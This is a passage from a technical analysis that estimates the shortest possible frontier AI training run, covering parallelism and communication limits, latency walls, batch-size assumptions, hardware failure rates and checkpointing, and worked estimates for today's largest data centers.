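| Tensor parallelism | about 8*B* × layers × √(*d* × *f* × chips per layer) |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2*Bd* × (stages − 1) |
| Expert parallelism | 2*Bd* × (layers − 1) × (1 − 1/expert groups) |

Data-parallel traffic doesn't depend on the batch size, so a larger batch spreads it over more arithmetic. Tensor parallelism causes the most traffic at first, but its traffic grows only as the square root of the number of chips that share a layer. On very large clusters, traffic is therefore lowest when tensor parallelism grows as the square root of the cluster size and the numbers of model copies and pipeline stages each grow as its fourth root.

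Chips can exchange data while they calculate, so communication adds no time as long as each exchange takes less time than the arithmetic. Under tensor parallelism, this requires each server to hold a square piece of a weight matrix with a side length of at least 4/3 times the ratio of the server's arithmetic speed to its network speed. For a server with eight H100s, connected to other servers by InfiniBand, that minimum is about 26,400. A faster chip with the same network needs larger pieces, so fewer servers can share a layer. This is why the H100 reaches its limit at slightly smaller training runs than the older A100.

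When bandwidth is the limit, developers can still shorten a run by adding chips, but the run becomes expensive. Utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so a cluster eight times larger is still four to five times faster.

### Idle time in pipelines

If a pipeline has *P* stages and the developer splits the batch into *m* micro-batches, each stage is idle for this share of the time:

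idle share = (*P* − 1) ÷ (*P* − 1 + *m*)

A pipeline with 120 stages and 120 micro-batches is idle half the time. With 1,200 micro-batches the idle share falls to 9 percent, but each micro-batch has a tenth as many tokens, which makes the matrices smaller again.

Developers have two ways to reduce idle time without so many micro-batches. They can give each group of chips several separate blocks of layers, so that every micro-batch passes through the pipeline several times. With *i* passes, *im* replaces *m* in the formula, but pipeline traffic is about *i* times as high. They can also change the order of work in the backward pass, a method that Qi and colleagues published in 2024. An earlier stage has to wait for the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, but no other stage has to wait for the gradient with respect to the weights, so chips can calculate weight gradients when they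 would otherwise be idle. This removes the idle time if there are at least 2*P* − 1 micro-batches, though it takes about twice as much memory.

### The shortest efficient step

These limits together determine how finely a developer can divide the running example before utilization drops. With 120 layers, the depth that Epoch AI uses in its own example, the paper's formulas give this layout for H100 servers:

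- 12 servers share each layer, because the pieces of its weight matrices must be at least 26,400 on each side.
- The pipeline has 120 stages of one layer each and needs about 240 micro-batches.
- There are 310 copies of the model, so that each micro-batch contains 591 tokens, the fewest that keep a server busy when the weights are in main memory.

That makes about 450,000 servers, or 3.6 million GPUs, with 12 tokens per GPU in each step. For this model, utilization starts to fall at around 12 tokens per chip, so a million chips with 44 tokens each are still well above that point.

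The length of a step in this layout is easy to calculate. One multiplication of the smallest efficient size takes 26,400 × 26,400 × 591 ≈ 4.1e11 operations. A server does about 4e15 per second, so this takes 104 microseconds. Each server handles 240 micro-batches and does six multiplications for each, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In general,

**shortest efficient step = 12 × layers × time for the smallest efficient multiplication**

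which comes to 0.15 seconds here. Neither the batch size nor the width of the model appears in this formula, because a developer can use more chips to handle a larger batch or wider layers. Depth does appear, because each layer has to wait for the one before. The Chinchilla models suggest about 185 layers for a model with 2 trillion parameters, which would raise the shortest efficient step to 0.23 seconds and the warning level to 19 tokens per chip.

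Erdil and Schneider-Joseph express the limit as the largest run that fits into three months. With 4 million tokens per batch and 100 layers, their formula gives 2e28 FLOP on H100s. They also wrote a simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide each run and lets batch size and depth grow with the model. The limit in the simulation is the point where utilization drops below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. For dense models, this limit is 2e28 FLOP on H100s, 3e28 on A100s and 3e27 on V100s, the generation before A100s.

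The model leaves out hardware failures and assumes that most communication overlaps with arithmetic. It also assumes that servers run near their peak speed, while real ones reach less than half of it. The figure of 3.6 million GPUs is therefore a theoretical best case, and a real cluster that large would take longer per step.

### The latency wall

Even a tiny message or multiplication takes some time, called its latency. A message between two servers takes about 1 microsecond over InfiniBand, and eight GPUs in one server take about 10 microseconds to add up a result over NVLink. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that an A100 never finishes a matrix multiplication in less than about 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices. They use 9 microseconds as the minimum for one multiplication and the exchange that follows it. Today's runs are far from this limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate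 that a typical multiplication in Falcon-180B's training took about a millisecond.

The latency wall follows from counting how many of these delays have to come one after another. Each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 4 × layers × latency. A compute-optimal run with *N* parameters and a batch of *B* tokens has 20*N*/*B* steps. The whole run therefore takes at least 80 × *N* × layers × latency ÷ *B*, and the largest model that can finish in a given time is

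**parameters = time × batch size ÷ (80 × layers × latency)**

With a latency of 9 microseconds, 120 layers and 4 million tokens per batch, a three-month run can train a model with up to about 365 trillion parameters. This takes 120*N*² ≈ 1.6e31 FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters. Epoch AI rounds these figures to 400 trillion parameters and 2e31 FLOP. Beyond this point, doubling the number of chips halves their utilization without speeding up training.

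A run that keeps all its chips busy meets the latency limit earlier. The efficient pipeline has 12 multiplications per layer in sequence instead of 4, so its steps take at least three times as long. The table shows what each limit means for the running example with 120 layers:

| Limit | Time per step | Time for 1.1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Latency wall | 4.3 milliseconds | 1.3 hours |
| Latency, with all chips busy | 13 milliseconds | 4 hours |
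| Memory and network bandwidth of H100 servers | 0.15 seconds | 1.9 days |
| Arithmetic of a million chips at 4e14 FLOP per second | 1.35 seconds | 17 days |

The latency wall therefore hardly matters for a run of this size. According to the model, arithmetic throughput limits a developer with a million chips long before bandwidth does, and bandwidth would become a problem well before latency.

### What shorter deadlines do

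A shorter deadline lowers both the latency wall and the limit for efficient runs more than proportionally. With half the time and the same batch size, a run can take half as many steps and so process half as many tokens. A compute-optimal model then has half as many parameters, so the training compute falls to a quarter. As long as the ratio of batch size to depth stays the same, both limits are proportional to the square of the available time.

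For one day, the formula allows 86,400 × 4e6 ÷ (80 × 120 × 9e-6) = 4 trillion parameters, which corresponds to 1.9e27 FLOP. (Starting from the rounded 2e31 would give 2.4e27.) These are the limits for other deadlines, at about 4 million tokens per batch:

| Length of run | Latency wall (FLOP) | Limit for efficient runs on H100s (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6e31 | 2e28 |
| 30 days | 1.7e30 | 2.2e27 |
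| 14.5 days | 4e29 | 5e26 |
| 7 days | 9e28 | 1.2e26 |
| 1 day | 1.9e27 | 2.4e24 |

With such small batches, a 5e26 FLOP training run would need at least 14.5 days to run efficiently. It could finish in a day only at very low utilization. The running example does better because its batch is 11 times larger.

### How much rests on the batch size

Both limits depend on the square of the batch size, so the batch size is the most important assumption in the model. Because the critical batch size rises as the loss falls, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume in their simulation that it grows as the sixth root of training compute. The running example then has a batch of 14 million tokens and takes 2.8 million steps. At 0.15 seconds per step, training efficiently would take at least 4.9 days, compared with 1.9 days for a batch of 44 million tokens.

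Zhang's law lets the batch grow faster. When Epoch AI used this law in its simulation, utilization in a three-month run started to fall at around 3e30 FLOP instead of 2e28. The limit also became more sensitive to the deadline, because a smaller run has less data and must also use a smaller batch. If the batch follows Zhang's law and depth follows the trend in the Chinchilla models, the reachable compute is proportional to the 2.5th power of the training time. The three-month limit of 3e30 FLOP then falls to about 3e28 for 14.5 days and 4e25 for one day.

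The DeepSeek LLM law, which gives the running example 158 million tokens per batch, would move the three-month limit to 3e33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. Estimates of the limit range from 2e28 to 3e33 FLOP, so the hardware alone does little to determine it. The uncertainty is smaller for the running example, because its scale is closer to that of the measurements behind Zhang's law.

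The evidence on depth is weaker still. The assumption that the number of layers grows as the 0.27th power of the number of parameters fits the models the Chinchilla team trained well, but the team didn't test whether wider models with fewer layers would have done as well. If so, a developer could shorten each step in proportion to the layers removed. A developer could also reduce the number of steps by training a larger model on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, but the model would be worse for the same compute.

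### Utilization on real clusters

The most direct way to test dividing a step more finely is to add chips while keeping the batch fixed. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) reports such a test on H100 servers with a batch of 32 examples. Utilization fell from 40 percent on 2 servers to less than 15 percent on 32, so 16 times as many chips gave less than 6 times the speed. Utilization also dropped by more than 30 percent for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models when the number of GPUs rose from 512 to 2,048.

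Careful engineering can preserve more of the speed. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a Swiss supercomputer. The engineers measured about 80 percent efficiency when they divided a fixed amount of work among 4,096 GPUs. Each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second, or roughly 3e14 FLOP per second. To reach this efficiency, the engineers had to change how they split the model and retune the network software, because the GPUs had been exchanging many small messages, each with its own fixed delay.

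MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long it takes to train a model to a set quality, also shows diminishing returns from adding chips. In the 2026 round, according to Wccftech, going from 4,096 to 8,192 GPUs cut the time for DeepSeek-V3 from 3.09 to 2.02 minutes on Nvidia's GB300 systems and from 4.38 to 3.34 minutes on the older GB200. Doubling the number of GPUs therefore made training 1.5 times as fast on the GB300 and 1.3 times as fast on the GB200. Some of the shortfall may come from larger batches, which need more data to reach the same quality. Fixed delays also take up a larger share of runs this short than they would of a real training run.

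Microsoft's result in the same round looks much better, but it comes from a test in which the total work grew with the cluster, so each chip's share stayed the same. Feedbagel's *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster* gives a step time of 1.27 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B on 7,168 GPUs, and almost the same on a larger cluster. The result shows that steps of about a second are possible with a large dense model, and that a larger network need not slow them down. It does not show whether the chips could have handled smaller shares.

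Meta has published the most about clusters of around 100,000 GPUs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that normal steps averaged about 20 seconds in tests on up to 98,000 GPUs. The running example would take 13.5 seconds per step on 100,000 chips, so Meta's tests were similar in both scale and work per chip. Nobody has publicly shown that chips can stay as busy with a tenth of that work per step.

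A cluster this large fills several buildings, and distance adds latency. Meta's engineers found that delays between GPUs were 7 times as long across racks as within a rack, 15 times as long across zones of a building, and 30 times as long across buildings. The links between zones and between buildings also have less capacity per GPU. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips usually can't do other work during tensor-parallel exchanges, so these have to stay on the fastest links. Some pipeline and expert traffic overlaps with arithmetic, as does most data-parallel traffic. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model within one zone or building and sends only gradients between buildings. In the running example's layout, a copy takes about 12,000 GPUs, so the same arrangement should be possible. DiLoCo would further reduce the traffic between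 copies, but that traffic already causes the least delay.

Software still makes a noticeable difference at this scale. Meta shortened the training steps of its Llama 4 models by up to 12 percent by replacing Nvidia's standard communication library with its own, which avoids extra copying of data within each GPU.

The lowest published utilization figure is for xAI. The Information, citing an internal memo, reports that it was around 11 percent when the company had about 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low but said that most competitors struggle to exceed 40 percent. The figure is weak evidence about the effect of scale because it is secondhand and doesn't refer to a single run, and The Information notes that researchers use training clusters in bursts. xAI's first large cluster also combined about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according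 to Tom's Hardware. In a run that uses all three types, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones unless the developer gives the faster chips more work.

On this evidence, steps of 1.35 seconds on a million chips are plausible but unproven. In the theoretical model, 44 tokens per chip is about four times the level at which bandwidth becomes a problem. In the fixed-batch tests, utilization dropped well before any such limit, although the models were much smaller. If utilization on a million chips fell from 40 to 20 percent, each step would take 2.7 seconds.

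### Faster links and mixture-of-experts models

Newer hardware mainly improves bandwidth. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems connect 72 GPUs by NVLink, where the H100 servers in the paper connect 8. In the H100 layout above, 96 GPUs share a layer of the running example. A GB200 or GB300 rack would hold 72 of them, so much more of the tensor-parallel traffic could stay on fast links. But the newer GPUs are also faster, so they need more data per second to stay busy.

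Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several hypothetical improvements to the H100. Because the reachable compute rises with the square of the time, the square root of each improvement shows how much faster a given run could finish efficiently:

| Hardware | Three-month limit, dense models (FLOP) | Shortest efficient time for a given run |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers with InfiniBand | 2e28 | 1 |
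| All latencies ten times lower | 1e29 | about 1/2 |
| NVLink speeds across the whole cluster | 4e29 | about 1/4.5 |
| Both | 5e31 | 1/50 |

Raising bandwidth or lowering latency achieves little without the other. Bandwidth is easier to buy, while latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware, according to Epoch AI. The researchers think a tenfold reduction in latency is about the most that anything like current technology allows.

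Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to keep chips busy, because each expert processes only part of the batch and has thinner matrices. In the paper's formulas, both limits are proportional to (batch size ÷ layers)² ÷ *E*, where *E* is the number of experts per layer, so these models can support larger runs only if their critical batch size grows faster than the square root of *E*. In the simulation, which assumes exactly square-root growth, the limit on H100s is 7e28 FLOP for mixture-of-experts models and 2e28 for dense ones. NVIDIA's successful Muon runs with batches of 75 million tokens suggest that mixture-of-experts models can train with large batches, but they don't show how the critical batch size changes with the number of experts.

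The paper also assumes that each token goes to one expert per layer and that all experts receive equal numbers of tokens. Current models often send each token to several experts, which adds traffic, and the other experts must wait for the busiest one. NVIDIA (2026) says that its newest systems can send this traffic while the arithmetic is running, so that it adds no time. This is a vendor's claim about short benchmark runs on up to 8,192 GPUs. With a hundred times as many chips, each chip would have much less arithmetic to do while the traffic is sent.

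## Time lost to hardware failures

The estimate of 14.5 days on a million chips assumes no chip fails. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, one would fail about every three minutes, and in an ordinary run each failure stops the whole cluster.

Every step ends with all copies of the model pooling their gradients, so when one chip stops responding, the rest wait for it. The failed chip also held part of its copy's weights, which the other chips running that copy need to continue. Replacing the chip also takes time. Salpekar and colleagues explain that standard communication software needs a full list of participants when it starts, so adding a new one means reconnecting every chip.

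To avoid starting from scratch, developers regularly save a checkpoint of the weights and the optimizer's averages. With Adam, that takes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 24 terabytes for the running example. After a failure, the developer's software has to find the broken machine, replace it, reconnect the chips, load the last checkpoint and repeat the training steps done since it was saved.

### How often chips fail

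If each chip fails at random about once every *F* hours, a cluster of *N* chips has a failure about every *F*/*N* hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, which is one every 3.1 hours, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). About 78 percent had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause, most often the GPUs themselves or their memory. Software bugs caused another 13 percent, and these need not become more frequent as a cluster grows.

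Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, tested the 1/*N* rule on 11 months of data from two Meta clusters and found that it held well for jobs on 32 to 4,096 GPUs. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 eight-GPU servers per day, from which they projected a failure every 1.8 hours on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes on 131,072. (They also give 7.9 hours for 1,024 GPUs, which *TrainMover* (2024) repeats, but the rate of 6.5 implies about 29 hours.) The larger cluster's rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over the year, as driver bugs and bad network links came and went.

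Other runs give a similar spread:

| Run or cluster | GPUs | GPU-hours per failure | Time between failures on a million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, Meta | 992 | at most 8,300 | 30 seconds |
| Meta's larger research cluster | up to 4,096 per job | 30,000 | 1.8 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | 16,384 | 51,000 | 3 minutes |
| Dense model, ByteDance | 9,600 | 134,000 | 8 minutes |
| Recurring job, Meta | 32,000 | 83,000 | 5 minutes |
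| Meta's figure for its largest cluster | 100,000 | 30,000 | 1.8 minutes |

The OPT figure comes from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey that cites over 40 interruptions in two weeks. The ByteDance figure is based on *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports 155 incidents in three months, not counting restarts that the engineers chose to make. The last two rows both come from Salpekar and colleagues but imply different failure rates per GPU. At the 32,000-GPU job's rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes. New hardware tends to fail more often at first, which may be part of the reason.

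Spreading a run over more chips hardly changes the total number of failures. The running example takes 347 million GPU-hours, so at the Llama 3 failure rate it has about 6,900 failures, whether it lasts 145 days on 100,000 chips or 14.5 days on a million. But each failure on the larger cluster idles ten times as many chips. If every stoppage lasts equally long, both runs lose the same number of days, which is a ten times larger share of the 14.5-day run.

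### How often to save

Saving often takes time away from training, while saving rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Let *c* be the time to save, *t* the training time between saves and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving adds *c*/*t* to the useful time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys *t*/2 of work, which adds *t*/(2*M*). The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal:

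**best interval between saves = √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)**

**extra time = √(2 × time to save ÷ mean time between failures)**

Young published this rule in 1974. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* applies it to Llama 3.1 405B. With 2 terabytes per second of storage bandwidth, saving the model took about 2.5 seconds, so the best interval was about four minutes and the extra time about 2.1 percent. At the same bandwidth, the running example's checkpoint would take 12 seconds. With saves of 10 seconds and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the rule gives:

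| | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Best interval between saves | 3 minutes 10 seconds | 1 minute |
| Extra time for saving and repeated work | 11 percent | 33 percent |
| Productive time, if restarts were instant | 90 percent | 75 percent |

The rule assumes that failures are rare compared with saves. Epoch AI's exact formula, which allows for several failures before the next save, gives 35 percent extra time on a million chips, so 74 percent of the total time is productive.

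Restarts make the result much worse. If each takes ten minutes, they add time equal to another third of the 100,000-chip run's useful time, and productive time falls to about 70 percent. On a million chips, another failure would interrupt 96 percent of restarts, so the run would barely advance.

### Faster saves and restarts

Developers can nearly eliminate the first loss by saving the model to memory instead of storage. All copies of the model hold the same weights, so after a failure the replacement chips can load them from an intact copy. Google did this for Gemini Ultra, and according to *Gemini* (2023), the share of productive time on its largest training job rose from 85 to 97 percent.

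ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, saves after every step. Each server copies its part of the checkpoint from the GPUs to its main memory and sends a backup to another server, while the GPUs go on computing. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, an ordinary save stopped training for 13 seconds and ByteRobust's for 0.02 seconds. Wan and his co-authors report that saving every step slows training by less than 0.9 percent in total. A failure then destroys about one step of work, unless the server holding the backup also fails before anyone has replaced the first machine. If failures are independent, the chance that this ever happens in the running example is less than 2 percent, assuming one backup and one minute to make a new one. Power cuts and similar events can destroy both copies at once, so developers still save to storage from time to time.

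Restart time is harder to reduce because parts of it grow with the cluster. In Meta's tests, connecting the chips took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. Finding a replacement machine took up to five minutes unless spares were standing by. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step. Even with spares, the whole restart took up to ten minutes on the full cluster.

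A cluster needs relatively few spare machines. ByteRobust keeps enough ready to cover 99 percent of cases, which means four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. Epoch AI estimates that a million-GPU cluster with 125,000 servers needs 480 spares if 20 servers fail every hour and each takes a day to replace. Newer systems may need more, since Kokolis and colleagues expect that a repair will involve a whole rack instead of a single server.

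Engineers also stop runs on purpose to change code or data. At ByteDance, these stops made up 11 percent of incidents in a three-month run of a dense model and 25 percent in a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model. ByteRobust applies many code and data changes during the next unplanned restart. It can also restart the program on the same machines in 65 seconds, compared with nearly 13 minutes to release and reassign 16,384 GPUs.

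### Continuing with fewer copies

A better way to avoid long restarts is to drop the copy of the model that contains the broken chip and let the other copies continue. Google and Meta have both done this. The main side effect is that the batch is slightly smaller until the copy returns.

According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google trained that model on several pods of 8,960 chips each and had hardware failures several times an hour. Its software removed the affected slice of chips and continued training at about 97 percent of normal speed. Each failure delayed training by tens of seconds, instead of the ten minutes or more needed to wait for healthy machines.

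Meta's version divides the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. Si and colleagues describe groups of about 4,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues used twelve groups of 8,192 GPUs to train a dense model with several trillion parameters, which makes their test the closest public match to the running example. While a failed group restarts, the others keep training. Once the failed group is ready, it downloads the weights from a healthy group during a normal step and contributes a gradient of zero to that step. After the update, all groups have identical weights again, and the others haven't had to wait for the restarted group to repeat the steps it missed.

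The engineers calculated that with a failure every 18 minutes, productive time would be 44 percent with full restarts of ten minutes and 80 percent with groups. The second figure assumes that each failure stops all the groups for a total of three minutes. In the test, the groups stopped for about three minutes when one of them failed and for another 100 seconds when it came back, which would reduce productive time to about 72 percent. Meta has since fixed two causes of delay but had not yet repeated the test. If failures came every 50 minutes, as the rate of the 32,000-GPU job implies, productive time would be 80 percent with full restarts and about 93 percent with groups.

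Losing groups doesn't seem to harm the model. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs with mixture-of-experts models that use 3 billion parameters per token. Even when the researchers removed three groups at a time for thousands of steps, the loss fluctuated but returned to normal. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy groups reduced the fluctuations. One short run on the full cluster also went as expected, but nobody has compared complete frontier runs with and without missing groups.

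A cluster of a million chips would hold about 86 copies of the running example's model. With a failure every three minutes and ten minutes to repair a copy, three or four copies would be missing at any time, which would reduce training speed by only about 4 percent. How long each failure stops all the copies matters more. Loosely synchronized training, such as DiLoCo, could shorten these stops further because its groups wait for each other only every few hundred steps.

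### Slow chips and silent errors

Some faulty machines keep running but slow down. Because all chips wait for the slowest, one slow machine can hold back thousands of chips. *MCCL* (2026) cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion, and *TrainMover* cites an average speed loss of about 35 percent from network problems and competing programs. A run that lost 35 percent of its speed for 72 minutes would lose about 25 minutes of work, more than twice as much as in a ten-minute restart.

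To find a slow GPU, Meta's software compares how long each GPU spends in communication. The slow one spends the least time there because it arrives last and waits least for the others. When a job hangs completely, the software traces which chips are waiting for which others. The software found the right server in 97.8 percent of about 1,500 deliberate faults. ByteDance's ByteRobust inspects GPUs every 10 seconds and the network every 30, which catches many faults that would otherwise show up only after a ten-minute timeout. If ByteRobust can't identify the exact machine, it removes the whole suspected group, typically eight machines of which one or two are faulty. ByteDance's older system, MegaScale, could detect such problems in the network traffic, but engineers had to find the machine by hand. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) credits MegaScale with more than 100 recoveries in a run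 of several weeks on over 10,000 GPUs.

A few machines often cause a large share of failures. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 servers, less than 2 percent of either cluster, that failed repeatedly although they passed the regular health checks. After these servers were removed, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs dropped from 14 to 4 percent.

The hardest faults to find are silent errors, where a chip returns a wrong number without reporting a problem. Pooling the gradients then spreads the error to every copy of the model. Meta traced 37 interruptions of its 32,000-GPU job to numerical errors on seven servers, and tracing some of them took days. At the same rate, a job on a million chips would have about 16 interruptions a day, or three if the developer removed each server after its first error. At ByteDance, cases where the loss or another quantity became undefined took 71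 minutes on average to resolve, so resolving 16 of them would take up most of a day.

Google's software finds faulty chips by immediately repeating any step that looks suspicious and comparing the results chip by chip. During the Gemini 2.5 training run, it repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed a real hardware error. It usually identified the faulty chip within minutes, whereas in earlier runs this took hours and many steps had to be discarded.

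### Productive time in practice

| Run | Chips | Productive time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 | over 90 percent |
| Meta's research jobs (2024) | 2,048 to 4,096 | about 90 percent |
| ByteDance, dense model (2025) | 9,600 | up to 97 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | several pods of 8,960 | 89 percent |
| Meta, recurring job (2026) | 32,000 | 95 to 97 percent |
| Meta, groups (2026) | 98,000 | 80 percent, calculated |

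These figures aren't strictly comparable. Google reports that its chips were computing for 93.4 percent of the run, but about 4.5 percent of the steps were repeats or later discarded, so the steps it kept took up about 89 percent of the time. The ByteDance figure is a peak. Later in the run, productive time declined somewhat when new code for long texts caused failures and the hardware broke more often. Productive time was also lower for the mixture-of-experts model. For its research jobs, Meta assumed ideal save intervals and five minutes each for saves and restarts.

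For a much larger cluster, the time lost per failure is more useful than the percentage. Meta's recurring job had a failure every two and a half hours and lost 3 to 5 percent of its time, or roughly five to eight minutes per failure. Google lost 6.6 percent, half of it in rare cases where its software couldn't continue with fewer chips. If "multiple times per hour" means two to six failures, each cost between 40 seconds and two minutes on average. The next table applies such losses to the 6,900 failures of the running example:

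| Time lost per failure | Total loss | Productive time, 100,000 chips | Productive time, 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 48 days | 75 percent | 23 percent at most |
| 3 minutes | 14 days | 91 percent | 50 percent |
| 80 seconds | 6 days | 96 percent | 70 percent |
| 20 seconds | 1.6 days | 99 percent | 90 percent |

The first entry in the last column is far too optimistic because it ignores failures during restarts.

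### Do failures limit the size of a cluster?

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures don't limit the size of a training cluster in practice. It defines the limit as the number of GPUs at which saving a checkpoint takes as long as the average time between failures. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 70 million GPUs if the developer saves to storage, and about 560 million if each GPU sends its data to four others. When the model grows with the cluster, Epoch AI finds no practical limit.

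This definition sets a low bar, since Epoch AI's own exact formula gives a productive time of only 37 percent at 70 million GPUs. If failures and checkpoints may add at most 10 percent to the training time, the limit is 200 times smaller, about 360,000 GPUs with saves to storage and 2.8 million with saves to memory. The formula also leaves out the time needed to restart. Epoch AI separately estimates that loading a checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B from storage would take about five minutes, which is longer than the time between failures on a million GPUs.

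Epoch AI is still probably right that there is no fundamental limit. Saves can take almost no time, and with Google's software a failure need not stop a run for more than tens of seconds. But the time lost at a given size depends on engineering that nobody has publicly demonstrated on a million chips. If Google's average loss per failure held on a million chips, about 60 to 80 percent of the time would be productive at the Llama 3 failure rate, or slightly less after allowing for the missing copies. If each failure instead took the three minutes that Meta expects from its groups, about half the time would be productive.

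## A worked estimate of the shortest run

The length of the running example now depends mostly on how many chips its developer has. The largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, the company also known as xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. These are its five largest sites by computing power, with the time each would need for the example at 40 percent utilization if no chip ever failed:

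| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for chips and servers | Days for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 12 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 17 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 21 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 676 MW | 23 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 MW | 23 |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of peak speed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page from August 2026, equates 1.112 million of them with 2.2e21 8-bit operations per second, or about 2e15 each. The 16-bit peak is half that, about 1e15, and the example uses 40 percent of it, or 4e14 FLOP per second.

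The site's chips are faster than H100s, so it has fewer of them than its H100-equivalent total. In August it had about 110,000 GB200 and 330,000 GB300 processors, each counted as 2.53 H100s. Amazon's chips are slower than H100s. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* equates about 500,000 Trainium2 chips with 300,000 H100s. The actual number of chips matters because failures depend on it rather than on chip speed.

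The estimates are rough and change quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. It says about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A single run rarely gets a whole site, and Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner. The estimate below assumes one developer has all of it.

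### The estimate for today's largest site

With 20 percent extra data and a batch of 44 million tokens, the calculation for Colossus 2 is:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.2 × 4.1e13 | 4.9e13 |
| Steps | 4.9e13 ÷ 4.4e7 | 1.1 million |
| FLOP per step | 6 × 2.04e12 × 4.4e7 | 5.4e20 |
| Useful FLOP per second | 1.475e6 × 4e14 | 5.9e20 |
| Time per step | 5.4e20 ÷ 5.9e20 | 0.91 seconds |
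| Time for all steps | 1.1 million × 0.91 seconds | 11.8 days |
| Number of chips | 1,475,000 ÷ 2.53 | 583,000 |
| Time between failures | 50,000 hours ÷ 583,000 | 5.1 minutes |
| Productive share | e^(−80 seconds ÷ 5.1 minutes) | 77 percent |
| **Wall-clock time** | 11.8 ÷ 0.77 | **15 days** |

The failure rate is close to the one Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, and the 80-second pause is the middle of the range that Google's figures for Gemini 2.5 imply. The run makes progress only when no chip has failed in the previous 80 seconds. If failures are random, the chance of this is e^(−pause ÷ average time between failures). The formula accounts for failures during a pause, which become common on larger clusters.

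The number of chips limits how short this run can be. A developer with this site could also choose a smaller batch. With a batch of 22 million tokens, the run needs only 10 percent extra data and takes 14 days, provided that halving the work per step doesn't lower the chips' utilization.

A training run at New Carlisle would take much longer than the site's computing power suggests. If each chip has the computing power of 0.6 H100s, the site has about 1.36 million chips. If these fail as often as Nvidia's, one fails every 2.2 minutes, productive time falls to 55 percent, and the run takes 39 days.

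### Ten times as many chips

A site ten times larger would have 14.75 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the whole world had in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At Colossus 2's current power use per H100-equivalent, the site would draw 12.5 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand. At Colossus 2's August cost per H100-equivalent, it would cost about $475 billion.

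Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about two years. The planned sites fall below that trend. The largest in Epoch AI's projections, Meta's Hyperion, reaches 3.7 million H100-equivalents in 2028.

Beyond the 3.6 million GPUs of the efficient layout, limited bandwidth leaves the chips idle more of the time. The cube-root rule from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph gives 25 percent utilization for the larger site, so each step takes 0.15 seconds and all the steps together take 1.9 days.

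Second, failures take up more of the time. By the time such a site exists, it will probably use newer chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* projects 196,800 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and 202,000 B300s for a site in Cedar Rapids, which implies that a Rubin chip equals roughly nine H100s. The tenfold site then needs about 1.7 million chips, and a chip fails every 108 seconds. The run is productive 48 percent of the time and takes 4 days.

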